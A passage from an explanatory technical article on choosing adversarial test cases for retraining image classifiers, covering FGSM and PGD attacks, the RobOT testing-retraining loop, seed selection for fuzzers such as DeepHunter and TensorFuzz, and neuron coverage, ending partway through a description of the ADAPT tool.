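# Choosing Adversarial Test Cases for Retraining Neural Networks: Seeds, Fuzzing Budgets and Selection Rules

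## Background: finding failures and training on them

Neural networks that classify images often misclassify slightly altered images, even when a person can hardly see the change. One way to make a network more robust, meaning less prone to such errors, is to search for altered images that it misclassifies and then retrain it with some of them added to its original training data. The search is usually automatic, and software engineers call it fuzzing, a term from the testing of ordinary programs, where a tool alters inputs repeatedly until one makes the program fail.

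Finding failures this way is easy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) report in *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* that their fuzzer, Clover, produced 144,247 failing images in five hours for a network trained on 50,000 images. Engineers rarely want to retrain on that many, partly because of the resources it takes and partly because the extra images can make the network worse at ordinary ones. So they have to choose which images to start from, how to alter them, how long to search, and which results to keep.

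### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and picks one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input x is a row of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A 32-by-32 colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 of these numbers. A neural network combines them through several layers, using many adjustable weights θ, and outputs one probability per class. It predicts the class with the highest probability.

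The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how far the output is from the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training lowers the average loss over the training data. The training program computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. An epoch is one pass through all the training data.

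The same calculation works on the input. If we hold the weights fixed and compute the slope of the loss for each pixel value instead, the result, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), shows whether to increase or decrease each pixel to raise the loss. Most of the attacks below use this gradient.

### Adversarial examples and the distance limit

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input altered slightly, on purpose, so that a network misclassifies it. They found such inputs by searching for the smallest alteration that would change the network's label. Random noise caused far fewer errors, so the networks were vulnerable to particular directions of change rather than to any small change. The same altered images often also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on different data.

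Testers call the original image the seed and an altered version of it a test case. Below, "test case" means one that the network gets wrong, unless stated otherwise.

Two common measures of how much a test case differs from its seed are the L2 and L-infinity distances. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel value. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. The two measures can rank a pair of changes in opposite orders. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, gives an L-infinity distance of 8 and an L2 distance of about 443. Changing only one value by 100 gives a distance of 100 on both measures.

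The tester sets a perturbation limit, epsilon (ε), and accepts only test cases within that distance of the seed. The set of all inputs within the limit is called the epsilon-ball around the seed. Under L-infinity, this ball is a box, because each pixel value can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others.

The limit also means that nobody has to label the test cases by hand. Each takes its seed's label, on the assumption that the alteration is too small to change what the picture shows. This assumption makes it possible to train on huge numbers of generated images, but it holds only as far as the distance tracks what people see. Some researchers also think the limit excludes too much. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) drops strict distance limits and alters images with fog, rain, blur and changes of lighting, because a car's camera will encounter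 these conditions whether or not the altered image stays within a small distance of the original.

### FGSM and PGD

The simplest gradient attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here sign(·) reduces each slope to plus or minus one, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The result is a corner of the L-infinity box.

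Their reasoning starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average weight size. The L-infinity distance stays at ε regardless of n, but the effect on the sum grows with n, so many invisible changes to a large image can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. At an ε of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On GoogLeNet, a much larger network for photographs, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label of an example image.

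The FGSM attack works, but its explanation is in doubt because it assumes that a seed and its FGSM version lie in one region where the network is linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lay in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crossed more boundaries between linear regions than a random direction did.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single large step with many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack:

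xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The superscript t counts the steps and α is the step size. At each step the attack computes a new gradient at the current image, moves every pixel value by α, and then applies the projection Π, which returns any value outside the epsilon-ball to its edge. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and an ε of 8. Without the projection, a value that moved in the same direction at every step would change by 14, which exceeds ε.

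PGD usually starts at a random point inside the ball, so a different start might lead to a point with much higher loss. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts around each of five images from each data set. The runs ended at many different points, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that PGD finds losses close to the highest that any attack using only gradients can find, though they conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

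### The min-max objective

If the trouble is that some point near each training image has a high loss, the direct remedy is to train on that point. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a single formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, δ is an alteration to the image and S is the set of permitted alterations, here every δ whose L-infinity size is at most ε. The inner maximisation is the attack. It finds the permitted δ that makes the loss L on the altered image x + δ as large as possible, with y still the seed's correct label. E averages this worst-case loss over images and labels drawn from the kind of data the network has to handle. The outer minimisation is training, which looks for the weights θ that make the average as small as possible. FGSM approximates the inner maximisation crudely, and PGD approximates it better.

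Adversarial training works toward this objective by using the current weights to make new adversarial examples from the training images throughout the run. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this with FGSM, weighting the losses on clean and altered images equally. Their digit classifier's error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

That improvement may not extend to stronger attacks. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large ε, the networks fitted those examples but showed no robustness against PGD. A one-step attack produces a very restricted set of images, and a network can learn that set without learning to resist other attacks. Training on PGD examples worked better, though the network's accuracy still depended on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8%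 under twenty-step PGD.

### The testing-retraining loop

Software engineers came to the problem from the habit of testing a product, fixing it and testing it again. Their version keeps the search for failures apart from the training, and a fuzzer can use whatever score it likes to guide the search. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, set it out as a short algorithm. (The first authors of the RobOT and Clover papers share a surname, so the names of the systems are the safer way to tell them apart.) The algorithm needs a trained network, its training data, a separate validation set, a type of attack, and a required level of robustness r. It then runs as follows:

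1. Attack the validation images and measure the share that the network still classifies correctly. If the share is at least r, stop and return the network.
2. Run a fuzzer on the current network, with the training data as seeds, to generate test cases.
3. Add the test cases, with their correct labels, to the training data.
4. Retrain the network on the enlarged data and go back to step 1.

The share in step 1 is the network's robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network gets right. The robustness gain is robust accuracy after retraining minus robust accuracy before, in percentage points. Wang and colleagues measured robustness empirically because the stricter alternatives are impractical. A guarantee that no two nearby inputs anywhere receive very different outputs would be ideal, but it is extremely hard to test or prove for a network of useful size.

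The fuzzer in step 2 works on the current network, so in a second round it looks for failures that remain after the first. Step 3 as written adds every test case the fuzzer returns. Selection is a separate procedure between steps 2 and 3, which Wang and colleagues justify by the resources retraining takes. Their experiments on selection and fuzzing compare networks after a single retraining, of 10 extra epochs or 40 for CIFAR-10, so the results are more informative about one round than about the effect of repeated rounds. They score the networks on a fixed attack set, meaning attacked images made in advance, which is convenient but can make a retrained network look more robust than it is.

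The loop can also be used with other fuzzers and for properties other than robustness. *QuoTe* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended it to fairness. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on one family of testing methods and describes a similar workflow, in which testers draw seeds, alter them repeatedly using a score as a guide, and then select a smaller set of the resulting inputs. In recent work, that smaller set often supplies the seeds for the next round.

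Researchers study the choice of test cases in two settings. In the first, a selection rule picks the test cases for retraining, called the suite, from a given pool of available test cases. One pool in the Clover experiments held 100,000 test cases made with FGSM and PGD. *Robust Active Learning (2021)* compares this setting to a single round of active learning, in which a training procedure chooses the data it will learn from, except that here the choice comes after training and draws on new data. In the second setting, a fuzzer first generates the pool within a fuzzing budget of time or attempts, and the rule then chooses from that pool.

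When several rules choose suites of equal size from one shared pool, any difference in robustness gain beyond random variation between training runs comes from the rules. When each method generates its own pool, a method may achieve a larger gain because its rule is better, its test cases are better, or it runs faster and gives its rule more to choose from. This setting is closer to practice, but its results are harder to interpret.

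### Why the failing inputs cannot serve as the retest

An input that exposes a fault in a program can also be used to check the fix. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A programmer corrects the faulty line and runs the program on that date again. If it passes, that is decent evidence that the fault is fixed, because the correction changed a rule that the program applies to every leap year.

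Once a network has been retrained on a test suite, passing that suite shows little more than that the training ran properly. Retraining adjusts the weights until the network labels those inputs correctly, and a large network can memorise individual training images along with their labels. In the Clover paper, Wang and colleagues warn of a "false sense of robustness". The FGSM-trained networks that collapsed under PGD had a similar problem. They had fitted the attack used in training but remained vulnerable to a stronger one.

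Engineers need to know whether a repair carries over to failures they have not seen. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind (2022)* includes this in its definition of a good repair. A network that fails on one image with a certain level of noise may fail on every image with that much noise, so fixing the one image is not enough. Engineers can check this by keeping some data out of retraining. *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization (2025)* does this for networks that classify the points of a graph. Because some test inputs had gone into retraining, the study treats the test set as an "inappropriate" measure of improvement and uses a held-out set instead.

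Vekariya and colleagues followed the same practice with their fog and blur, and accuracy on held-out fuzzed images still rose after retraining. The average gain was 77.53 points, ranging from 61.51 to 86.78 across benchmarks. Memorising particular images cannot explain this rise. But fuzzing also produced the held-out images, so the result mostly concerns new images altered in familiar ways, and it isn't comparable to gains measured against FGSM or PGD inside a small epsilon-ball.

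Retraining also differs from patching in how much it changes. A patch can break other parts of a program, but it usually changes only a few lines, whereas retraining may change every weight in the network. *Arachne (2019)*, which proposes editing selected weights directly, compared this approach with retraining and found that retraining fixed more inputs but also broke more that had been correct. One network's accuracy on its training data rose from 85.26% to 85.51% despite the new errors. *NeuRecover (2022)* reports a "shuffling effect", in which many improvements and many new errors appear at once, sometimes within a single class. Anyone checking a retrained network therefore has to test clean inputs as well as attacked ones, and cannot assume from an unchanged average that nothing broke.

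In ordinary testing, an input is useful if it reveals a bug. Wang and colleagues argue in the RobOT paper that when test cases are also used for retraining, we can't judge their usefulness without taking the retraining into account. Two images may fool the network equally well but differ in how much retraining on them improves it.

### Limits on the size of the suite

The most obvious reason to keep the suite small is training time. Adding all 144,247 of Clover's failures to a training set of 50,000 would make each epoch nearly four times as long, while adding a suite of 5,000 would make it 10% longer.

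The other reason is that retraining can lower clean accuracy. Fitting the altered images uses some of the network's capacity and shifts the boundaries between classes, which can leave ordinary images on the wrong side. The drop can be large with full adversarial training. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training. Few people repairing a working product would accept a loss of about eight points.

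In response, it has become customary to keep the change in clean accuracy within about 1% and to add a test suite no larger than about 10% of the training set. Wang and colleagues describe both customs in the Clover paper. Some experiments limit the suite's size by stopping the fuzzer after 5 to 20 minutes and using every test case it found. In one such run for QuoTe, the fuzzer produced 4,023 test cases for a CIFAR-10 network, about 8% of the size of the training set.

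Researchers apply these limits loosely. In the RobOT selection experiments, the suite was 1% to 10% of the pool, not of the training set. The Clover paper cites RobOT as an example of the 1% limit on accuracy loss, but in RobOT's own results, clean accuracy on SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers, fell 1.71 points, from 88.84% to 87.13%. On the other three data sets the loss was at most 0.26 points. Vekariya and colleagues report an average loss of 0.37 points and a worst case of 2.35 points. Both limits are conventions, and whether a 10% suite is too large may depend on the network.

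An engineer who can retrain on only a few thousand of a hundred thousand or more test cases has far too many possible suites to try each one and keep the best. The engineer therefore needs a way to predict which test cases will help. That selection starts with the choice of seeds, before any test cases are generated.

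## Choosing the seeds

Papers use "seed selection" to mean both choosing the images in a fuzzer's seed set before it starts and choosing which image to alter next while it runs. A result about one is therefore easy to mistake for a result about the other. Both choices matter, because a fuzzer that alters only 50 images during its whole run leaves most of a carefully chosen set of 1,000 unused.

### Which images enter the seed set

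Many fuzzers choose their seeds at random. DeepXplore, DeepTest and DeepHunter, three early tools for testing neural networks, used 2,000, 100 and 1,000 random images respectively in their evaluations. Zhi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Seed Selection for Testing Deep Neural Networks*, ran the first systematic study of whether choosing seeds deliberately works better. They judged seed sets by coverage, the number of errors the fuzzer finds, and the robustness of the network after retraining on those errors. Finding the best set for any of these goals is NP-hard, which makes an exact search impractical, so they designed an approximate strategy for each.

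The coverage strategy borrows from ordinary software testing, where engineers often reduce a large collection of inputs to the smallest set that runs the same parts of a program. It replaces code coverage with neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the inputs activate above a threshold. A finer version, k-multisection coverage, divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts the sections reached. The strategy builds its set by repeatedly adding the image that reaches the most new neurons or sections.

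The seeds for finding errors were images the network was unsure about, as measured by the gap between its two highest class probabilities. An image with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.45 has a gap of 0.03 and probably lies near a boundary between two classes, so a small change may move it across. An image with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.01 has a gap of 0.96 and needs a larger change. The images with the largest gaps and a set spread evenly over the whole range served as checks. Choosing seeds by a "surprise" score, which measures how unusual an image's neuron activations are compared with those of the training data, found more errors than random choice on the two simplest data sets but had no clear advantage on the other two.

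For robustness, they followed RobOT and took the images with the largest loss gradients.

Two further strategies are meant to serve all three goals at once. Both use dominance, where one image dominates another if it is better on at least one measure and worse on none. The "new coverage increase" strategy ranks images by dominance on confidence, gradient and the coverage each would add to the set so far. The "coverage first" strategy fills part of the set using the coverage strategy, then uses dominance on confidence and gradient to fill the rest. For MNIST, 154 of its 200 seeds were chosen for coverage and the other 46 for confidence and gradient.

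Zhi and colleagues tested these strategies on eight networks, two for each of four data sets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-10. They used seven fuzzer configurations, including DeepHunter, TensorFuzz and a fuzzer without coverage guidance. Seed sets held 2%, 3% or 5% of the available images, which apparently came from the test sets. A 2% set held 200 images, or 500 for SVHN. Most fuzzers ran for 5,000 iterations, with five repeats of each configuration. The whole study took more than 14,000 runs.

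To measure robustness, they added errors amounting to between 1% and 10% of the training data and retrained. They then scored each network on two sets of images, one of errors that the fuzzers had found but that were not used in retraining, and one of FGSM and PGD versions of the test images in equal numbers. The table gives averages over the four data sets. The error counts come from DeepHunter guided by neuron coverage, with the smallest seed sets.

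| How the seeds were chosen | Errors found | Accuracy on held-out errors (%) | Accuracy on FGSM and PGD images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 7,012 | 51.82 | 14.88 |
| k-multisection coverage | 6,284 | 52.60 | 14.75 |
| Low confidence | 17,070 | 46.59 | 16.08 |
| High confidence | 5,105 | 49.57 | 15.26 |
| Even spread of confidence | 10,259 | 49.89 | 15.58 |
| Large loss gradient | 10,771 | 47.55 | 14.71 |
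| New coverage increase | 14,099 | 52.54 | 14.62 |
| Coverage first | 11,709 | 52.86 | 14.93 |
| Random | 6,102 | 49.71 | 14.92 |

Low-confidence seeds led to almost three times as many errors as random seeds but did much less for robustness. Networks retrained from low-confidence seeds scored 3.12 points lower on held-out errors than those retrained from random seeds, and 1.16 points higher on FGSM and PGD images. The advantage on attacked images appeared on three of the data sets but not on SVHN, where low-confidence seeds gave 5.55% and random seeds 5.80%. Choosing seeds by loss gradient, which was supposed to improve robustness, did worse than random choice on both measures.

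The combined strategies did better on held-out errors, where "coverage first" beat random choice by 3.15 points. Zhi and colleagues conclude that "coverage first" outperforms random selection on all goals, but its average advantage on attacked images was 0.01 points. The paper includes significance tests for coverage and error counts but none for these accuracies. The figures in its robustness table are labeled as improvements in the title but treated as accuracies in the text. The choice of seed set greatly changed how many errors the fuzzer found, but all nine sets gave accuracies within 1.5 points of each other on attacked images.

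One likely reason is that retraining used suites of fixed sizes, so a larger pool gave the selection rule more errors to choose from but did not put more of them into the training data. Many of the extra errors may also have been nearly identical. Zhi and colleagues counted two images as different errors if their hashes differed, so changing a single irrelevant pixel could produce a new error. They acknowledge that this can inflate the counts and that several errors may share one cause.

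Low confidence is still a good rule for an engineer who only wants to find errors quickly. The fuzzer found 9,900 errors on SVHN within 2,000 seconds, including the 90 seconds spent ranking the images by confidence, compared with 750 from random seeds. The "new coverage increase" strategy took 140,000 seconds (about 39 hours) to choose its SVHN seeds, whereas "coverage first" took 2,900 seconds. Seeds chosen for one network usually also beat random seeds on another network for the same task, so an engineer may not have to repeat the selection after every change to the network. The advantage over random seeds shrinks as the seed set grows, because a large random sample contains many useful images.

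### Choosing images that differ from one another

An engineer can choose a set of images that differ from one another instead of scoring images one by one. How well this works depends on how the engineer measures difference. Zhi and colleagues tested the seed rule of an earlier tool, DeepMetis, which compares images pixel by pixel. The rule achieved good coverage on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but did poorly on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Pixel distance is a poor guide to content in photographs. Two pictures of the same dog against different backgrounds can be further apart in pixel distance than pictures of a dog and a cat on the same lawn.

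*AdapFuzzer* (Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues, 2026) compares features instead. A network turns each image into a short list of numbers, typically 128, and the fuzzer measures the distance between the lists. One version of the network responds mainly to shapes and the other to textures. Both were trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and stay fixed while the fuzzer runs, so the measure doesn't depend on the network under test.

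The seed pool starts with one image and grows to 100. At each step, the program draws 20 candidates at random, finds each candidate's distance to its nearest neighbour in the pool, and adds the candidate with the largest distance. Suppose candidate A is 3 units from one pool image and 4 from another, while B is 1 unit from the first and 9 from the second. The program adds A, because B nearly duplicates an image already in the pool.

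The training of the feature network may limit the variety this produces. Training uses a triplet loss, which compares an image with one of the same class and one of a different class, and requires the different-class image to be further from the first by a set margin. Dan and colleagues argue that this also spreads out the images within each class. But nothing in the loss as they define it pushes those images apart, so the pool may vary more between classes than within them.

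When Dan and colleagues replaced the seed rules of several existing fuzzers with this one, performance consistently improved. The complete AdapFuzzer system, which also has a new way of altering images, reached higher coverage and found more errors than the fuzzers they compared it with. Zhi and colleagues also found large effects on coverage and errors found, but their results give little reason to expect an equally large effect on robustness.

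### Which image the fuzzer alters next

The fuzzer DeepHunter keeps its images in a queue, which at first contains only the seeds. In each round, DeepHunter picks an image from the queue and alters it, for example by changing its brightness, adding noise or rotating it slightly. If the network mislabels the altered image, the fuzzer saves it as a test case. If the network labels it correctly but the image increases coverage, the fuzzer adds it to the queue and may alter it again in a later round. The fuzzer discards all other altered images. After a while, the queue contains many descendants of the original seeds.

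TensorFuzz favours the newest images in its queue. It shortlists the last five and one drawn at random from the whole queue, then picks one of the six with equal probability. The reasoning comes from ordinary fuzzing, where an input that has just reached a new part of a program often leads to other new parts nearby.

DeepHunter favours images that it has seldom altered. Vekariya and colleagues give its rule as follows:

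P(s) = 1 − g(s)/γ, with a minimum of p_min

Here g(s) is the number of times the fuzzer has altered image s, and γ controls how fast the image's chance of selection falls. If γ is 20 and p_min is 0.2, a new image has a value of 1. The value falls to 0.75 after five alterations and to 0.2 after sixteen, then stays there so that the fuzzer can still select old images.

Xie, Chen and colleagues, in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, compared seed-selection strategies on LeNet-4, a small network for handwritten digits. They started from 500 test images that the network classified correctly and ran 2,000 iterations guided by neuron coverage. DeepHunter's rule found 2,096 errors, and a uniform random pick from the queue found 2,030. The strategies of TensorFuzz and DeepTest, which both favour recent images, found 680 and 677. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *DeepHunter*,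 concluded from larger experiments that diversity "generally weighs more" than recency, both for raising coverage and for finding errors.

"Diversity" here means spreading the picks over the queue, whereas AdapFuzzer measures how different the images look. In the LeNet-4 experiment, DeepHunter's formula found only 3% more errors than a uniform pick, so most of the benefit came from not favouring the newest images.

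### Many test cases from few seeds

If a fuzzer chooses unevenly what to alter next, some seeds will be overrepresented in the retraining suite. Suppose it makes 1,000 test cases from 100 seed pictures, and an engineer draws 100 of the test cases at random for retraining. If every seed produced ten test cases, the suite will contain versions of about 65 different pictures. If instead five seeds produced 162 test cases each and the other 95 produced two each, about 81 of the 100 will come from those five. The remaining 19 or so will come from about 18 other pictures, so the suite will cover only about 23.

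The number of test cases alone isn't enough to determine this. In experiments by Zhi and colleagues, DeepHunter made 8,455 test cases from 200 low-confidence MNIST images, an average of 42 per image. Either pattern could produce that average.

DeepHunter's rule does not fully prevent the uneven pattern, because it counts alterations separately for each image in the queue. Whenever a descendant of a seed increases coverage, it joins the queue with its own count, starting at zero. A seed with many such descendants can take up a large share of the run even though the fuzzer has altered each descendant only a few times. Vekariya and colleagues address this with Equalized Sampling, which keeps one count for each original seed. Once the count exceeds a limit, normally 100, the fuzzer moves on to the next image in the queue.

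One study compared Equalized Sampling with the strategies of DeepHunter and TensorFuzz on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). It combined each strategy with seven coverage criteria on each dataset, and ran each of the resulting 84 set-ups for 15,000 iterations. The seeds were all the test images that the network classified correctly, rather than a sample of them, and ranged from 7,400 images for CIFAR-100 to 24,166 for SVHN. The study then measured the share of seeds that led to at least one test case.

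On average, TensorFuzz's strategy used 6.99% of the seeds, DeepHunter's 64.61% and Equalized Sampling 77.58%. Equalized Sampling's advantage over DeepHunter varied widely between datasets. It used 83.10% of the GTSRB seeds against DeepHunter's 65.00%, but on SVHN the two were almost equal, at 48.82% and 48.10%. Varying the limit between 50 and 250 changed the result by only about one percentage point.

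Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many SVHN seeds failed to trigger new coverage whatever the strategy. The run may also have been too short to reach every seed. If each iteration alters one image, 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of 24,166 seeds. The same limit explains much of TensorFuzz's low figure, since only about one in six of its picks, or 2,500 in a run, comes from the whole queue. The effort each seed receives therefore depends on the fuzzing budget as well as the strategy.

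Running time depended heavily on the coverage criterion and little on the seed strategy. The fastest criterion, latent space class dispersion, measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from the average for its class. Fuzzing with it took 128 minutes on average. Two related criteria, which also compare an image's representation with those of the training data, took 148 and 152 minutes. Neuron coverage took nearly nine times as long as class dispersion, and k-multisection coverage averaged more than two days. On CIFAR-100, k-multisection coverage took six and a half days, compared with 126 minutes for class dispersion. The longer running times brought little benefit, since the gains after retraining differed only modestly between criteria.

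### What the FuzzInsight gains measure

The average gain of 77.53 points in *FuzzInsight* is large partly because the networks' original accuracy was close to zero. Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on test cases made under one coverage criterion and measured the gain in accuracy on test cases made under the others. A fuzzer saves an image only when the original network gets it wrong, which is why accuracy before retraining averaged only 2.82%. After retraining, it averaged 80.36%. The original network would be much more accurate on a random sample of foggy or blurred images, so retraining would have less room to improve it.

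They measure stability by the change in clean accuracy. They conclude that the loss stays below 3 points, although the worst case is given as 2.35 points in one place and 3.1 in another part of the paper.

The seed strategy made a large difference to both measures on CIFAR-100. Equalized Sampling gave a gain of 84.05 points and raised test accuracy by 3.42 points. DeepHunter's strategy gave a gain of 77.40 points. TensorFuzz's gave a gain of only 23.95 points, and test accuracy fell by 42.77 points. Equalized Sampling and DeepHunter's strategy performed similarly on the other data sets, with DeepHunter's slightly better on SVHN. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that a wide range of seeds matters most when the images are complex and varied. They may well be right, but they took their seeds from the test set, which makes the evidence hard to interpret.

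### Why seeds for retraining should come from the training data

Test images are reasonable seeds if the aim is only to find errors, because they already have labels and the network has not been trained on them. DeepHunter started from test images for this purpose. But if the engineer retrains on the resulting test cases, the network can learn the test images themselves, since each case is a slightly or heavily altered copy of a test image with the correct label attached. Its score on the test set then no longer measures how well it handles images it has never seen.

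In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the original network classified 7,400 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and those 7,400 became the seeds. Retraining can raise test accuracy by correcting some of the other 2,600 images, or lower it by causing errors on some of the 7,400. The rise of 3.42 points must come from the 2,600 images that were never seeds, so it may reflect real learning. But the test could hardly detect damage from retraining, because Equalized Sampling used up to 99.4% of the seeds, so the pool contained altered, correctly labelled copies of almost every image on which retraining could have caused a new error. Vekariya and colleagues call the test set an independent benchmark because its unaltered images stayed out of retraining, but keeping those images out isn't enough to make it independent.

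TensorFuzz's strategy used only about a tenth of the CIFAR-100 seeds, so most of the 7,400 images had no copies in the pool. This could explain part of the 42.77-point fall. The narrow range of seeds may have harmed the network more, or the harm may have been easier to detect in the test. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The held-out test cases have a similar weakness. They came from other fuzzing runs that used the same seeds, so a network might be trained on a foggy version of a photograph and then tested on a blurred version of the same photograph. Spreading the effort evenly over the seeds makes this overlap more likely. In the earlier example, suppose the engineer splits the 1,000 test cases at random into two halves, one for retraining and one for checking. About 90% of the test cases in the checking half share a seed with one in the retraining half when five seeds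 dominate, and nearly all do when each seed has ten test cases. A strategy that uses more seeds could therefore show a larger gain even if the network learned nothing more about fog or blur in general.

The study by Zhi and colleagues has the same problem to a smaller extent. Its held-out errors came from the same fuzzing runs as the retraining data, so the two shared seeds. The FGSM and PGD images covered the whole test set, of which only about 2% had served as seeds. The results on these attacked images are therefore more trustworthy than those on the held-out errors, but the choice of seeds also made the least difference to them.

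Using training images as seeds avoids the problem because nobody uses them to measure the network's accuracy. The RobOT loop works this way. However, a network usually classifies its training images with higher confidence, and seeds classified with high confidence tend to yield fewer errors, so the search may take longer. Engineers with spare labelled images can instead reserve some as seeds and use them for neither training nor evaluation. In both cases, any fuzzed images kept for checking the result should come from seeds that contributed nothing to the suite. Engineers have to divide the seeds before fuzzing, because randomly dividing the finished test cases would put versions of the same image in both groups.

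## Generating test cases by neuron coverage

Once an engineer has chosen the seeds, the fuzzer needs a score to decide which altered images to keep. The first tools for testing neural networks used neuron coverage because their developers assumed that inputs which activate more of a network expose more of its faults. They also hoped that retraining on these inputs would make the network more robust, but the evidence for this is weak.

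### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Code coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has run. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that ran, and path coverage is the share of possible routes through it. If the tests ran only 60% of the statements, they could easily have missed a fault in the other 40%. Engineers therefore write tests to reach the rest and fix the bugs they find, which usually improves the program. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compares activating a neuron to running a statement, and a pattern of active neurons across several layers to a path.

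DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one input activates above a threshold, in 2017.

DeepGauge, a later set of criteria, includes the finer k-multisection coverage, which divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into k equal sections:

k-multisection coverage = sections reached / (k × all neurons)

Suppose a network has four neurons, each with a training range of 0 to 1, and k is 4. Two images produce these outputs:

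| Neuron | Image 1 | Image 2 | Above 0.5 at least once | Sections reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | yes | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | yes | 2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | no | 1 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.2 | no | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, neuron coverage is 2 out of 4, or 50%. The k-multisection coverage is 5 out of 16, or 31%. One image could activate all four neurons, but it can reach only one section per neuron. Full k-multisection coverage therefore needs at least four images.

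Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would raise neuron coverage to 75% with the same images. The effect is much larger in real networks. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the coverage of suites of 100 unaltered images on eight networks. Average coverage was 85.61% with a threshold of 0 and 1.20% with a threshold of 0.75. In the Clover paper, Wang and colleagues also complain that coverage criteria can be too easy to satisfy or hard to tune.

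A deeper problem with the analogy to code is that a statement either runs or doesn't, whereas a neuron's output varies continuously and the tester chooses the threshold for calling it active. Yan and colleagues suggest that a network's behaviour may depend on the whole pattern of outputs rather than on separate neurons switching on. Even if each neuron did detect one feature, high coverage could leave a lot untested. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network with one neuron for vehicles and another for stop signs. A single picture containing both gives full coverage without testing the network on a stop sign alone or on an empty road. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, and a fuzzer that only maximises coverage could target just the one in which every neuron is active.

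### Steering an image toward chosen neurons

DeepXplore and a later tool, DLFuzz, alter images to increase coverage, whereas DeepHunter alters them at random. DeepXplore and DLFuzz pick some neurons inside the network, compute how each pixel affects the sum of those neurons' outputs, and change the image to raise the sum. The calculation is the same as in a gradient attack, with neuron outputs in place of the loss.

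These tools differ mainly in how they pick neurons. DeepXplore picks at random among neurons that no input has yet activated. In its original form, it also compares several networks built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of error, so it needs no labels. DLFuzz works with one network and offers four selection rules, which favour neurons that are often active, rarely active, close to the activation threshold or connected by large weights.

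*Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) found that no fixed rule for selecting neurons worked well everywhere. Among the existing tools, DeepXplore's rule reached the highest neuron coverage on LeNet-4, but a mixture of DLFuzz's rules did so on LeNet-5, a similar network for handwritten digits. The paper also measured top-k coverage, which counts the neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one input. On this measure, picking neurons at random beat all the existing tools on both networks.

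### How ADAPT learns which neurons to excite

ADAPT, the tool that Lee and colleagues built in response, learns a rule while it runs. It starts from one seed and works as follows:

1. It describes every neuron by 29 yes-or-no features. Some are fixed, such as the type of layer, its position in the network and the size of the neuron's weights. Others change during the run, such as how often the neuron has been active.
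2. It scores the neurons with a strategy, which is a vector of 29 numbers between −1 and 1, one for each feature. A neuron's score is the sum of the numbers for the features it has. ADAPT selects the ten neurons with the highest scores.
3. It alters the image to excite those ten neurons: x′ = x + λ · ∇ₓ Σ n(x). Here n(x) is the output of a selected neuron, the sum runs over all ten, and λ sets the step size. ADAPT repeats this step three times with the same neurons.
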